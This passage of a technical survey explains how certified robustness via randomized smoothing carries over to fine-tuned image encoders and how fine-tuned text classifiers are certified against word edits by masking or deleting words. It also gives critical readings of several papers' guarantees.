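Pre-training added seven points at radius 0.25 and nothing at 1.0. The unlabelled images helped about as much, and using both was hardly better than using either alone. Perhaps each mainly gives the network more images to learn from. The mixture matches SmoothAdv at the two smaller radii and does worse at the larger ones, though it is much simpler for the customer.

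These experiments don't test whether robustness survives ordinary fine-tuning. According to Qiu and colleagues, earlier work of this kind trained each network on the same noise in both stages. Salman and colleagues found that standard adversarial training of the base classifier gives noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv. The encoders that did well against the attacks used by Shafahi and colleagues might therefore give small certified radii under smoothing.

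### Pre-training an encoder to remove noise

*Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification* builds noise into self-supervised pre-training. The method, DMAE, works as follows.

1. Add Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 to an ImageNet photograph and divide it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Hide three quarters of the patches and pass the rest, still noisy, through the encoder.
3. Have a smaller network, the decoder, reconstruct the whole clean photograph from the encoder's output.
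4. Train both networks to reduce the squared pixel error, then discard the decoder.

Filling in the hidden patches requires the encoder to represent what the photograph shows, and cleaning up the visible patches requires it to distinguish the image from the noise. The decoder is deliberately small so that most of this processing happens in the encoder.

Fine-tuning then adds a linear head to the encoder and updates all the weights on noisy images. Besides the usual term, the loss has one that penalises predictions on single noisy copies that differ from the average prediction, and another that penalises an average prediction that is spread over many classes. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. The second row comes from the comparison by Deng and colleagues.

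| System | Parameters | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT-large | 857 million | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Large ViT, plain noise training | 304 million | 70.2% | 51.8% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
| DMAE, base ViT | 87 million | 69.6% | 57.9% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
| DMAE, large ViT | 304 million | 73.6% | 64.6% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

The base ViT beats the denoising system at radii of 1.0 and above with a tenth of the parameters. The large ViT outperforms plain noise training by 3 to 13 points, but some of that lead may come from the extra loss terms, so it may overstate the benefit of pre-training. Pre-training at σ = 0.25 also seems to help at higher noise levels, since certifying a radius of 3 takes far more noise than that.

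These results come from a single dataset, with noise used in both pre-training and fine-tuning. The paper also reports good transfer to CIFAR-10, but on enlarged images, so those radii may need converting to the original image size.

### What the sensitivity of the features can predict

It would be useful to know before adapting an encoder how much robustness will carry over. Nern and colleagues prove a bound for frozen features and a linear head. Let S be the average, over n images from the target task, of the furthest that any allowed perturbation can move the features:

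S = (1/n) Σ max ‖φ(xᵢ + δ) − φ(xᵢ)‖₂.

With probability at least 1 − ρ over the choice of images,

average loss under attack − average clean loss ≤ C₁·w·S + C₂√(ln(2/ρ)/(2n)),

where w measures the size of the head's weights. The bound rests on these assumptions:

- The loss changes at most C₁ times as fast as the head's scores. For the usual cross-entropy loss C₁ is 2, and w is then the length of the longest weight vector of any class.
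- The loss always lies between 0 and C₂.
- The n images are independent draws from the target distribution, and the classifier is fixed before anyone draws them. This rules out the head's own training images.

The proof is short. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation that moves the features by t changes each score by at most wt, and so changes the loss by at most C₁wt. Averaging over the images gives the first term. The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and accounts for the difference between the n images and the whole distribution.

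The next table compares the first term with measured losses. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

| Encoder | Target | S | w | Largest rise the bound allows | Measured rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 0.14 |
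| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 60 | 4.14 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 2.0 | 213 | 9.4 |

Giving ten classes equal probability produces a loss of only 2.3, so a guarantee that the loss will rise by no more than 8.6 is of little use. S is more useful as a warning sign. For the ImageNet encoder, it was 1.27 on ImageNet itself, and the targets where it was much higher were the ones where robustness collapsed. The bound also suggests keeping the head's weights small. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder, a penalty on the weights reduced w from 4.4 to 2.1 and the measured rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46.

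The bound cannot give a radius for an individual photograph, because it only limits an average. An average rise of 0.1 could mean a rise of 0.1 on every image, or a rise of 5 on one image in fifty and none on the rest. Nern and colleagues also estimate S with a 20-step attack, which can miss the largest movement, so their S may be too small for the bound to hold.

Wang and Arora (2024) prove another result about averages in *Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Transfer Learning*. They keep a set of pre-trained models fixed, add a simple new model to the set's combined output, and train the new model on attacked target images. The gap between the loss on the n training images and the expected loss shrinks like 1/n if the pre-trained models already have a very small loss under attack on the new task, and like 1/√n otherwise. A robust starting point can therefore reduce the number of target images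 needed, but the result again provides no radius for individual images.

### When freezing the encoder is the wrong choice

Nern and colleagues also compared keeping the features frozen with full fine-tuning, and with training the head first and then all the weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, using the same attack sizes as before.

| Encoder | Target | Head only | All weights | Head, then all weights |
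|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9%, 42.2% | 94.2%, 3.9% | 93.9%, 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0%, 56.2% | 95.1%, 40.0% | 95.0%, 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5%, 56.8% | 90.1%, 7.5% | 89.2%, 27.1% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4%, 15.8% | 98.6%, 38.4% | 98.5%, 44.5% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2%, 0% | 95.7%, 63.5% | 95.6%, 73.9% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2%, 85.3% | 93.9%, 85.8% | 93.9%, 85.9% |

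Freezing the CIFAR-100 encoder preserves the most robustness, as Shafahi and colleagues would expect, but freezing the ImageNet encoder is the worst choice on all three targets. The values of S suggest that the ImageNet encoder had little robustness to preserve. On Fashion-MNIST, its frozen features moved by 53.2 on average, and training the head and then all the weights reduced this to 5.1. On CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-100 encoder started with an S of 0.98, and full fine-tuning raised it to 8.9.

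Some of the contrast may come from the attacks, since the perturbations used against the ImageNet encoder were only an eighth as large. The frozen ImageNet result on CIFAR-10 is also surprisingly low. Shafahi and colleagues measured 22.7 per cent for a similar transfer under an attack five times as strong, so the details of pre-training or resizing must matter a lot.

A customer could measure S on unlabelled target images before choosing a method. If S is about as low as on the encoder's training data, freezing the encoder is probably safer. If S is much higher, fine-tuning may do better, though Nern and colleagues found that S does not predict how robust the fine-tuned network will be.

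### Do robust encoders give more accurate classifiers?

Robust networks can be better starting points for other tasks than standard networks, although they are usually less accurate on the task they were trained for. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared the two on 12 image datasets. With frozen features, the best robust encoder had higher average clean accuracy than the standard one on all 12, although some differences were too small to be significant. The largest gains were on CIFAR-10, from 81.3 to 95.5 per cent, and CIFAR-100, from 60.1 to 81.2 per cent. After full fine-tuning, the robust encoders were ahead on nine datasets, by at most about three points.

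The best encoder was often not very robust. The best results came from training against perturbations of length 3 for CIFAR-10 and length 1 for CIFAR-100. For the other datasets, the best length was about ten times smaller. Salman and colleagues suspect that strong adversarial training removes fine detail that some tasks need. CIFAR images lose less because enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads every detail over many pixels. When the researchers first shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 pixels, the differences between datasets largely disappeared.

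Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, argue that robustness does not cause the gains. If real photographs occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, a network's accuracy on the old and new tasks depends only on its behaviour on that surface, but an attacker can move an image off it. Changing the network's behaviour off the surface can therefore make it more or less robust without affecting its accuracy on either task.

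Xu and colleagues propose that regularisation, meaning any restriction on how complex the encoder can become, is the better explanation, and that adversarial training helps because it acts as a regulariser. They prove that stronger regularisation lowers an upper bound on the target loss minus the source loss. This difference can also shrink because the source loss rises, so the theorem does not guarantee higher accuracy on the new task. In their experiments, from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, they found cases where the more robust encoders transferred worse.

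The two papers are compatible. Adversarially trained ImageNet encoders are often good starting points, especially with frozen features, but making an encoder more robust does not reliably make it transfer better. Good accuracy after transfer is also weak evidence that any robustness transferred too. Nern and colleagues used an ImageNet encoder from Salman, Ilyas and colleagues. With frozen features, it classified 87 per cent of Fashion-MNIST images correctly, but none correctly under attack.

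## Can certification be made cheaper for each new task?

Certification can take less computation, but the largest reductions that preserve the guarantee require certifying the same images again for each task. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which invalidates the old certificates, so the owner has to repeat the usual 100,000 noisy forward passes per image for every fine-tuned version. At the 110 seconds per ImageNet image that Cohen and colleagues measured, certifying 500 images for ten tasks at three noise levels would take about 19 days on one processor.

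### Stopping the count early

Many images do not need 100,000 votes. To certify a radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.5, the owner only has to show that p_A is at least Φ(0.5), or 0.69, and 19 unanimous votes are enough to do so at α = 0.001. But the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the number of votes was fixed in advance. Checking the bound repeatedly and stopping when it is favourable raises the error rate above α.

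*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) solves this with confidence sequences, bounds that stay valid however often one checks them, so the procedure can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) timed a version of this method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. It cut certification time from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was almost the same as with the full sample count, at 40.9 against 41.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 45.6 against 45.4 per cent on ImageNet.

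This makes certification five to eight times faster and uses nothing from earlier models, so it works for any fine-tuned network and any new images. It is therefore the baseline for methods that reuse old results.

### Reusing the old model's votes

Incremental Randomized Smoothing, the method of Ugare and colleagues, derives a new certificate from an old one by measuring how often the two networks disagree. Let F be the old base classifier and F′ the new one, and suppose they give different labels to at most a share ζ of the noisy copies of x. If F′ does not return A on some copy, then either F did not return A there or the two networks disagree. The probability of the first event is therefore at most the sum of the other two:

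P(F′ ≠ A) ≤ P(F ≠ A) + P(F′ ≠ F) ≤ (1 − p_A) + ζ.

So F′ returns A on at least a share p_A − ζ of the copies. Putting this into the one-sided formula gives

R ≥ σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ),

as long as p_A − ζ is above one half. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and ζ = 0.005, the new share is at least 0.985, and the radius falls from 0.58 to 0.54.

To estimate ζ, the owner runs F′ on some of the noisy copies that F has already labelled and counts the disagreements. The noise can be recreated from its random seeds, so the stored data was less than 2 MB in the largest experiment. Because F does not have to run again, this takes half the computation of estimating ζ from fresh noise.

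Fewer samples are needed because a proportion close to 0 or 1 is easier to estimate than one near 0.5. To estimate a proportion to within half a percentage point with 99 per cent confidence, Clopper–Pearson needs about 41,500 samples if the true value is 0.05 and 216,900 if it is 0.5. ζ is usually close to 0 when the change to the network is small, whereas p_A can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose that A won 80,000 of the old network's 100,000 votes, and that the new network agrees with the old one on all of the first 1,000 copies. The lower bound on p_A is 0.796 and the upper bound on ζ is about 0.007, so the new network's share for A is at least 0.789. At σ = 0.25 this gives a radius of 0.20. Counting 1,000 fresh votes instead would give a radius of only about 0.18, and reaching 0.20 that way would take more than 10,000 votes.

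When p_A is close to 1, making a fresh count is as easy as estimating ζ. Ugare and colleagues therefore switch to a fresh count when the old bound on p_A reaches 0.99 for CIFAR-10 or 0.995 for ImageNet. The worked example has p_A = 0.99, which is the CIFAR-10 threshold, so the method would use a fresh count there instead of the disagreement bound.

The certificate is false only if the bound on p_A or the bound on ζ is false, so its error rate is at most α + α_ζ, or 0.002 when both are 0.001. This holds even though both estimates use the same noise, because adding the error rates does not require the errors to be independent. However, the new network must not have been trained on the stored noisy copies, because it would then agree with the old network more often on those copies than on fresh noise.

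### How much the disagreement bound saves

Ugare and colleagues tested compressed networks, not fine-tuned ones. They compared how long their method and certification from scratch took to reach the same average certified radius on 500 images. The comparison excluded the time spent certifying the original network.

| Change to the network | Dataset and noise level | Fresh count | Reusing votes | Speed-up |
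|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 2.91 hours | 0.71 hours | 4.1 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 27.8 hours | 22.5 hours | 1.24 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | ImageNet, σ = 1.0, larger target radius | 53.9 hours | 40.6 hours | 1.33 |

At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the average speed-up for this kind of rounding was only about 1.3, because p_A tends to be closer to 1 when there is less noise. Deleting the smallest 20 per cent of the weights made the method slower than a fresh count on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and 1.0, with a speed-up of 0.87. The average ζ in those ImageNet tests was 0.08 to 0.09, and a ζ of 0.09 would reduce the radius in the worked example from 0.58 to 0.32.

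Fine-tuning often changes predictions more than rounding the weights does, so the bound would probably be of little use after a long tuning run. A new count is also needed to show that tuning a network to tolerate noise has increased a radius, because the bound's p_A − ζ can never exceed p_A.

Both networks must also use the same labels. If F distinguishes birds from lorries and F′ distinguishes willow warblers from chiffchaffs, they disagree on every copy and ζ is 1. The bound therefore suits updates to a classifier for an existing task, not transfer to a new one. But if the new task only merges old classes, such as replacing 20 breeds with the single label "dog", the owner can recount the stored votes under the new labels without running any network.

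### New prompts and new heads on stored features

CLIP matches an image's features to a written prompt for each class, such as "a picture of a ship", so a user can change the classifier by rewording the prompts, without training. The disagreement bound applies because the rewording doesn't change the labels.

Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, tried this with 80 prompt templates for ImageNet, treating 70 as already certified and 10 as new. Templates with almost identical text features could still produce very different values of p_A. They therefore choose the most similar certified template separately for each image, by comparing the labels that the certified and new templates give to 10,000 noisy copies. If the two disagree on less than 1 per cent of the copies, they use the bound; otherwise they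 run a full count. At σ = 0.25, only about 30 per cent of images had a close enough match. For CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, the speed-up was 1.32 at σ = 0.25 and 0.94, a slowdown, at σ = 1.0.

The published algorithm also understates its error rate. It picks the closest of 70 templates and then bounds ζ using the same copies, but the lowest of 70 observed disagreements is likely to be low partly by chance. Dividing both error rates by 70 would correct this while raising the bound on ζ only slightly, from about 0.008 to 0.009 for 50 disagreements in 10,000 copies.

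Nirala and colleagues found a much better shortcut, which is to reuse the image features. New prompts do not change the image encoder, so its features for the noisy copies stay the same. The method stores all 100,000 feature vectors for each image and repeats only the final comparison for each new set of prompts. This gives the same vote counts, and therefore the same certified radius, as running the encoder again. Certification takes 1.44 seconds per image instead of 67, and most of that time is spent reading the features from disk. With larger encoders, certification was 286 times faster for a ViT-B/16 and about 1,000 times faster for the largest ResNet tested.

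The same method should work for any new head on a frozen encoder, even one with new labels, because the votes are recounted for each head. A customer of a hosted encoder could also store the returned features and pay for the queries only once. This works only if the encoder, noise level and images stay the same and the head is not trained on the stored copies. The ResNet-50 features also need a lot of storage, at 205 MB per image for each noise level, or about 100 GB for 500 images.

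To save space, Nirala and colleagues also tried replacing the stored features with a multivariate Gaussian distribution fitted to them. This needs 8.4 MB per image and is about 137 times as fast as a full count, but it estimates the radius without proving it, and some estimates were larger than the certified radii. Lowering p_A by 1 per cent removed the overestimates in their tests, but is not guaranteed to work for other images.

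These methods also certify radii for images after CLIP has resized them and standardised their colours. Nirala and colleagues report that CLIP's robustness measured on the original pixels is very limited, so the methods speed up certification but don't make the certificates more useful.

### Updating stored activations when few weights change

If fine-tuning changes the encoder, its stored features are out of date. In *Sparse Transfer Learning Accelerates and Enhances Certified Robustness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore change only a small share of the convolutional weights and store every layer's output for the noisy copies. To certify the new network, they update these outputs instead of recomputing them.

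They compared three ways of choosing which weights to change: scattered weights anywhere in the network, whole channels, and dense blocks of weights (group-wise selection). Scattered changes leave the most freedom in training, but changes to whole channels or blocks are faster to process. The next table shows results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with about 1,000 noisy copies per image. Each cell gives certified accuracy at radius 0.25, then the share of certification time saved.

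| Weights changed | Scattered | Group-wise | Whole channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55.1%, 77.6% | 54.0%, 87.2% | 53.4%, 92.1% |
| 4% | 57.9%, 46.6% | 56.8%, 75.2% | 56.2%, 82.2% |
| 16% | 60.3%, 10.2% | 59.1%, 49.3% | 58.8%, 55.4% |
| 64% | 61.1%, 1.2% | 60.5%, 12.5% | 60.3%, 15.8% |

Dense transfer, which changes all the weights, certified 61.2 per cent. Group-wise changes to 4 per cent of the weights took a quarter of the time but certified 4.4 percentage points less. That loss is larger than the benefit of pre-training, since training directly on the target task without it certified 60.4 per cent, only 0.8 points below dense transfer.

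Li and colleagues recover some of the loss with two additions. One penalises changes in the guaranteed output range of each neuron, and the other lets the set of trainable weights change during training. Together they raise the 4 per cent group-wise result to 59.3 per cent, but they also raise dense transfer to 62.2 per cent.

A more serious problem is whether the updated outputs are correct. Suppose a layer with weights W originally received the input a, so that its stored output is Wa. Fine-tuning changes the weights by D, and changes in earlier layers alter the input by Δ. The new output is

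(W + D)(a + Δ) = Wa + D(a + Δ) + WΔ.

The first term is stored, and the second takes little compute because D is mostly zeros. The third is the effect of the unchanged weights on the changed input. After a few layers nearly every input has changed, so computing this term takes about as much work as running the layer normally.

Li and colleagues describe a procedure that adds the second term to the first, and they do not mention the third. In a network with two layers that each multiply by a single weight, 2 and then 3, an input of 1 gives stored outputs of 2 and 6. If fine-tuning changes the first weight to 2.1, the correct outputs are 2.1 and 6.3, but the procedure as described would leave the second output at 6 because the second layer's weight has not changed. The large savings suggest that the experiments omitted the third term.

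If so, the votes come from a function other than the fine-tuned network, so the certificates do not apply to that network. They could still be valid for the function that produced the votes, since its output depends only on the noisy image. The owner would then have to deploy that function, and so run the old network as well as the update. A simpler way to keep the results exact is to fine-tune only the last few layers and store the features that enter them.

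Even with a correct update, the old and new tasks must share their inputs, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The CIFAR-10 experiment used CIFAR-10 images for both pre-training and the target task. Most transfer learning involves new images, which have no stored outputs. Computing those outputs requires running the old network on every noisy copy. If the update takes a quarter as long as an ordinary count, certifying one new task would therefore take about 1.25 times as long as that count.

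The method is more useful when each image must be certified for many tasks. Li and colleagues also used CelebV-HQ, a collection of face videos labelled with 83 attributes. They pre-trained on 40 attributes and treated each of the other 43 as a separate task. Certifying an image for all 43 would take the equivalent of about 12 full counts instead of 43. When they trained on only 1 per cent of the target data, they could certify 52.7 per cent of images by making group-wise changes to 2 per cent of the weights, compared with 54.2 per cent for dense transfer and 39.2 per cent for direct training.

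### Replacing the noisy copies with a formula

Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, does not run the network on any noisy copies. For an encoder φ with a linear head, it works as follows.

1. Run the clean image x through the encoder, and compute the Jacobian J, which lists how fast each feature changes with each pixel value.
2. Treat the encoder as linear around x, so that φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + Jε. Gaussian noise on the pixels then produces approximately Gaussian class scores, whose mean and spread follow from a formula. The spread includes an allowance for uncertainty in the head's weights.
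3. Convert this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion formula is called the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often class A has the highest probability, and compute a lower confidence bound on p_A and a radius in the usual way.

Drawing these lists is much faster than running a network. Certification took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a very small computer, certification time for a compact network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

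Lin and colleagues' argument does not establish their claim that the method preserves formal guarantees. The confidence bound in step 4 covers the random error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the real network's votes. A theorem in the paper limits the error of step 3 when the spread of the scores is small, but the limit contains an unknown constant, and the method does not subtract this limit from p_A. The theorem does not cover the linear approximation in step 2 either. That approximation is meant for small ε, whereas noise of σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28.

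The formula can overstate the radius. Suppose a network takes a single number as input and returns A between −0.1 and 0.1 and B everywhere else, with constant scores in each region. At x = 0 the derivative is zero, so the formula implies that noise has no effect and p_A is almost 1. At σ = 0.5, the reported radius could be as large as 1.9. In fact, only 16 per cent of the noisy copies get label A, and the network's own label changes at a distance of 0.1.

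The published results suggest that errors of this kind are common. The following comparison uses CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5.

| Certified accuracy at radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting real votes | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

A radius of 0.5 requires a p_A of at least 0.84. If 81 per cent of the images really had such a stable correct label, counting 100,000 votes would have confirmed a radius of 0.25 for nearly all of them, but it did so for only 4.8 per cent. The formula probably overestimates p_A by a wide margin, although Lin and colleagues present the higher figures as stronger robustness without noise training.

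Applying the certificates to the method's own predictions instead of the real vote does not make them valid. The smoothing theorem requires p_A to be the share of noisy inputs that a fixed function assigns to A, and the Dirichlet calculation at x does not give such a share. The radii are therefore estimates, and an attack that changed the method's prediction within one of them would prove that radius wrong.

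*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) also replaces most of the sampling, here with a model trained to predict the vote counts. It reports a certified accuracy curve similar to that of Cohen and colleagues, but Lin and colleagues point out that the method has no formal guarantee. They also say that preparing its training data takes 180 to 190 hours.

An owner could still use a fast estimate to choose between fine-tuned versions or noise levels, after checking it against real counts on a few images. The chosen model would then need an ordinary count with fresh noise, so that an error in the estimate could lead to a poor choice but could not make the final certificate false.

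## How are fine-tuned language models certified?

Researchers certify a fine-tuned text classifier by hiding or deleting random words instead of adding Gaussian noise, then taking a vote as they would for images. The certified radius is a number of edits to the text, and the guarantee covers the label the classifier assigns. Guarantees for open-ended answers are much less developed.

### Counting edits instead of measuring distance

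Gaussian noise suits images because pixel values are numbers. Adding 0.25 to the word "film" has no meaning, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) calls the Gaussian assumption ill-defined for text. Noise could be added to the vectors that a language model turns words into, but an attacker edits the words themselves. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) examined Text-CRS, a method of this kind, and found that it could not certify even one general edit to a text of more than two words.

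The radius of a text certificate is a number of edits, counted in one of two ways. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions where their words differ, so a radius of 2 covers any substitution of up to two words. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Changing "the plot was good" to "the plot was not good" takes one insertion, which a Hamming certificate doesn't cover because the two texts have different lengths.

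Early certificates covered a narrower range of attacks. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certified BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, against synonym substitutions. The guarantee holds only if the attacker uses the synonyms the defender expected.

### Masking most of the words

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a synonym list. Its method, RanMASK, keeps k randomly chosen words of an h-word text and replaces each of the others with a mask, a symbol that stands for a missing word. The base classifier F labels many such copies, and RanMASK returns the most common label, A.

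Suppose an attacker substitutes d words. In any copy where the masks hide all d of them, the altered text looks exactly like the original, so F treats both alike. Only the other copies can change their votes. Their share is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k)/C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The attacker can therefore reduce the vote share p_A by at most Δ, and A still wins if p_A − Δ is above one half.

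Suppose a 20-word sentence has two altered words, and each copy masks 80 per cent of its words. The first altered word is masked with probability 16/20, and the second is then masked with probability 15/19, so both are masked in 63.2 per cent of copies. Δ is the remaining 36.8 per cent, and A needs more than 86.8 per cent of the votes. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Altered words | All hidden at 80% masking | Votes needed | All hidden at 90% masking | Votes needed |
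|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 63.2% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 69.5% |
| 3 | 49.1% | Impossible | 71.6% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 28.2% | Impossible | 55.3% | 94.7% |
| 6 | 20.7% | Impossible | 47.9% | Impossible |

Even a unanimous vote cannot certify a single word unless the masking rate is above 50 per cent.

Zeng and colleagues loosen the condition by multiplying Δ by β, the share of votes for A among copies that show at least one altered word. They found β almost equal to p_A when they picked the altered words at random, and use p_A in its place. But an attacker does not pick words at random. In the 20-word example, suppose p_A is 0.80 and every copy that shows either of two key words votes for A. The loosened condition gives 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.368 = 0.505, which certifies two words. Yet changing those two words could lower A's share by 36.8 percentage points, to 43.2 per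 cent. Setting β to 1 restores the strict guarantee.

The published radii also seem to be one word too large. Zeng and colleagues report certifying over half the texts against five altered words on AG News (short news reports in four topics) and two on SST-2 (positive and negative sentences from film reviews). They also report a median of one word at masking rates of 40 per cent on AG News and 20 per cent on SST-2, which their condition rules out. Their pseudocode increases d until the condition fails and then returns that value, which would explain the error. If the experiments used this pseudocode, the medians of five and two should be four and one.

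### Why masked-word pre-training helps

Pre-training taught BERT and its successor RoBERTa to predict masked words from context, so they can already process the mask symbol and infer some of the missing content. But BERT's pre-training masked only about 15 per cent of the words, far fewer than certification requires. Zeng and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on the target task with masked texts, drawing new masks at each training step, so that it learns to classify from the few words left.

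How well masking works depends on the task. On AG News, the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy fell only from 96.2 per cent at 40 per cent masking to 91.1 per cent at 90 per cent. On SST-2, it fell from 92.4 per cent at 20 per cent masking to 81.4 per cent at 80 per cent, and at 90 per cent training failed, with accuracy no better than guessing. Many words in a news report indicate its topic, but a short review may have only one word that shows the writer's opinion, and heavy masking usually hides it.

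Random replacement words reduce accuracy more than masks do, probably because they add misleading content. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), which smooths a classifier of combined text and images, replacing a quarter of the words reduced accuracy from 100 to 32.4 per cent. The paper therefore certifies only against words added at the end of a text. The noise then changes only the added words, and accuracy stayed at 88.8 per cent with half of them replaced.

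If fine-tuning takes too much compute, the owner can adjust the prompt instead. *CR-UTP* (2024) improves a prompted model's accuracy on masked text without retraining the model, and uses the same masking certificate.

### Deleting words instead of masking them

Deletion smoothing removes random words and closes the gaps, which extends the guarantee to insertions and deletions. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the method and applied it to two-class malware detection. CERT-ED extends it to any number of classes.

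Each word disappears independently with probability p. If an attacker substitutes r words, all of them disappear with probability pʳ, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. As with masking, A keeps its majority if

p_A − (1 − pʳ) > 1/2.

If the attacker inserts r words instead, a copy loses all of them with probability pʳ, so A keeps at least pʳ × p_A of the votes. A loses fewer votes this way than when r words are substituted, and the same is true when r words are deleted. A radius that holds for r substitutions therefore holds for any mixture of r edits. At a deletion rate of 90 per cent, the largest possible radius is 6, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. If A has 95 per cent of the votes, the radius is 5.

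Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on shortened texts and compared deletion with masking on five datasets. Deletion was slightly more accurate on the four with longer texts, for example 88.3 against 86.9 per cent on the IMDB film reviews. They suggest that a long run of masks may confuse the model, while masking has the advantage of preserving the length of a short text. Masking's similarity to masked-word pre-training is therefore useful but not essential, since fine-tuning can also prepare the model for missing words.

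The median radius for both methods was 2 on IMDB and 6 on spam detection, but the deletion certificates also cover insertions and deletions. All of these certificates use α = 0.05, whereas image experiments usually use 0.001. On the spam test set of 2,378 e-mails, an α of 0.05 allows up to 119 false certificates on average.

### Letting a language model repair the text

A larger language model can fill in the masked words itself before it classifies the text. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) introduced this idea, which adapts the denoising method used for images but doesn't require training a second network. In the version by Ji, Hou and colleagues, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), each vote works as follows.

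1. Mask random words in the text.
2. If the masking rate is at most 60 per cent, ask the model to complete the sentence fluently while keeping its meaning. At higher rates, simply remove the masks, because guesses would often change the meaning.
3. Ask the same model to classify the result.

The repair step takes only the masked copy as input, so it counts as part of F and the masking certificate still applies. Ji and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, an early open instruction-following model, without fine-tuning it. Certified accuracy was higher than with masking alone at every radius they tested, from 1 to 10 per cent of the words. At 5 per cent, which is one word in a 20-word sentence, it improved by 11.5 per cent on SST-2 and 26.3 per cent on AG News, apparently in relative terms.

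Filling in the masked words can help only with the smallest certificates. Certifying one word requires masking more than 50 per cent of the text, and certifying two requires masking more than 70 per cent, at which point the method no longer fills in any words. Any gains at larger radii must come from removing the masks, which makes the copies resemble those of deletion smoothing. Filling in words adds another run of the language model to each vote. *CluCERT* (2025) also replaces masked words, using words with similar meanings.

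### Deleting more words from longer texts

At a fixed deletion rate of 90 per cent, a 20-word message keeps about two words and a 1,000-word review about 100, which may be far more than the classifier needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, increase the rate with the length of the text:

deletion rate = the larger of p_min and 1 − k/length.

They choose k so that a text of average length loses words at the minimum rate, p_min. IMDB reviews average 231 words, so with a p_min of 90 per cent, k is 23. A 1,000-word review then loses 97.7 per cent of its words and keeps about 23. Against substitutions alone, this raises the largest possible radius from 6 to 29.

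The simple counting argument no longer works because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. Variable noise levels for images cause the same problem. The proof handles it.

1. Find the longest sequence of words that the original and edited texts share in the same order. Any copy made only of these words could have come from either text.
2. Compare each copy's probability under the two deletion rates. For a given pair of texts, the ratio depends only on how many words the copy keeps.
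3. Assume the worst F, which gives label A to the copies whose probability falls most, until the known votes for A run out. This yields a lower bound on p_A after the edit. (Formally, it is a knapsack problem, in which one fills a fixed capacity with items of different weights and values.)
4. Check every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r edits, and increase r until one fails. There is no need to check individual texts, because the rate depends only on length.

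The variable rate causes little loss because one edit hardly changes it. If an attacker inserts a word into the 1,000-word review, the average number of original words kept falls from 23 to 22.98, while the number kept in each copy typically varies by about 4.7. Copies made at the two rates are therefore almost indistinguishable, unlike copies of a large image made at slightly different noise levels.

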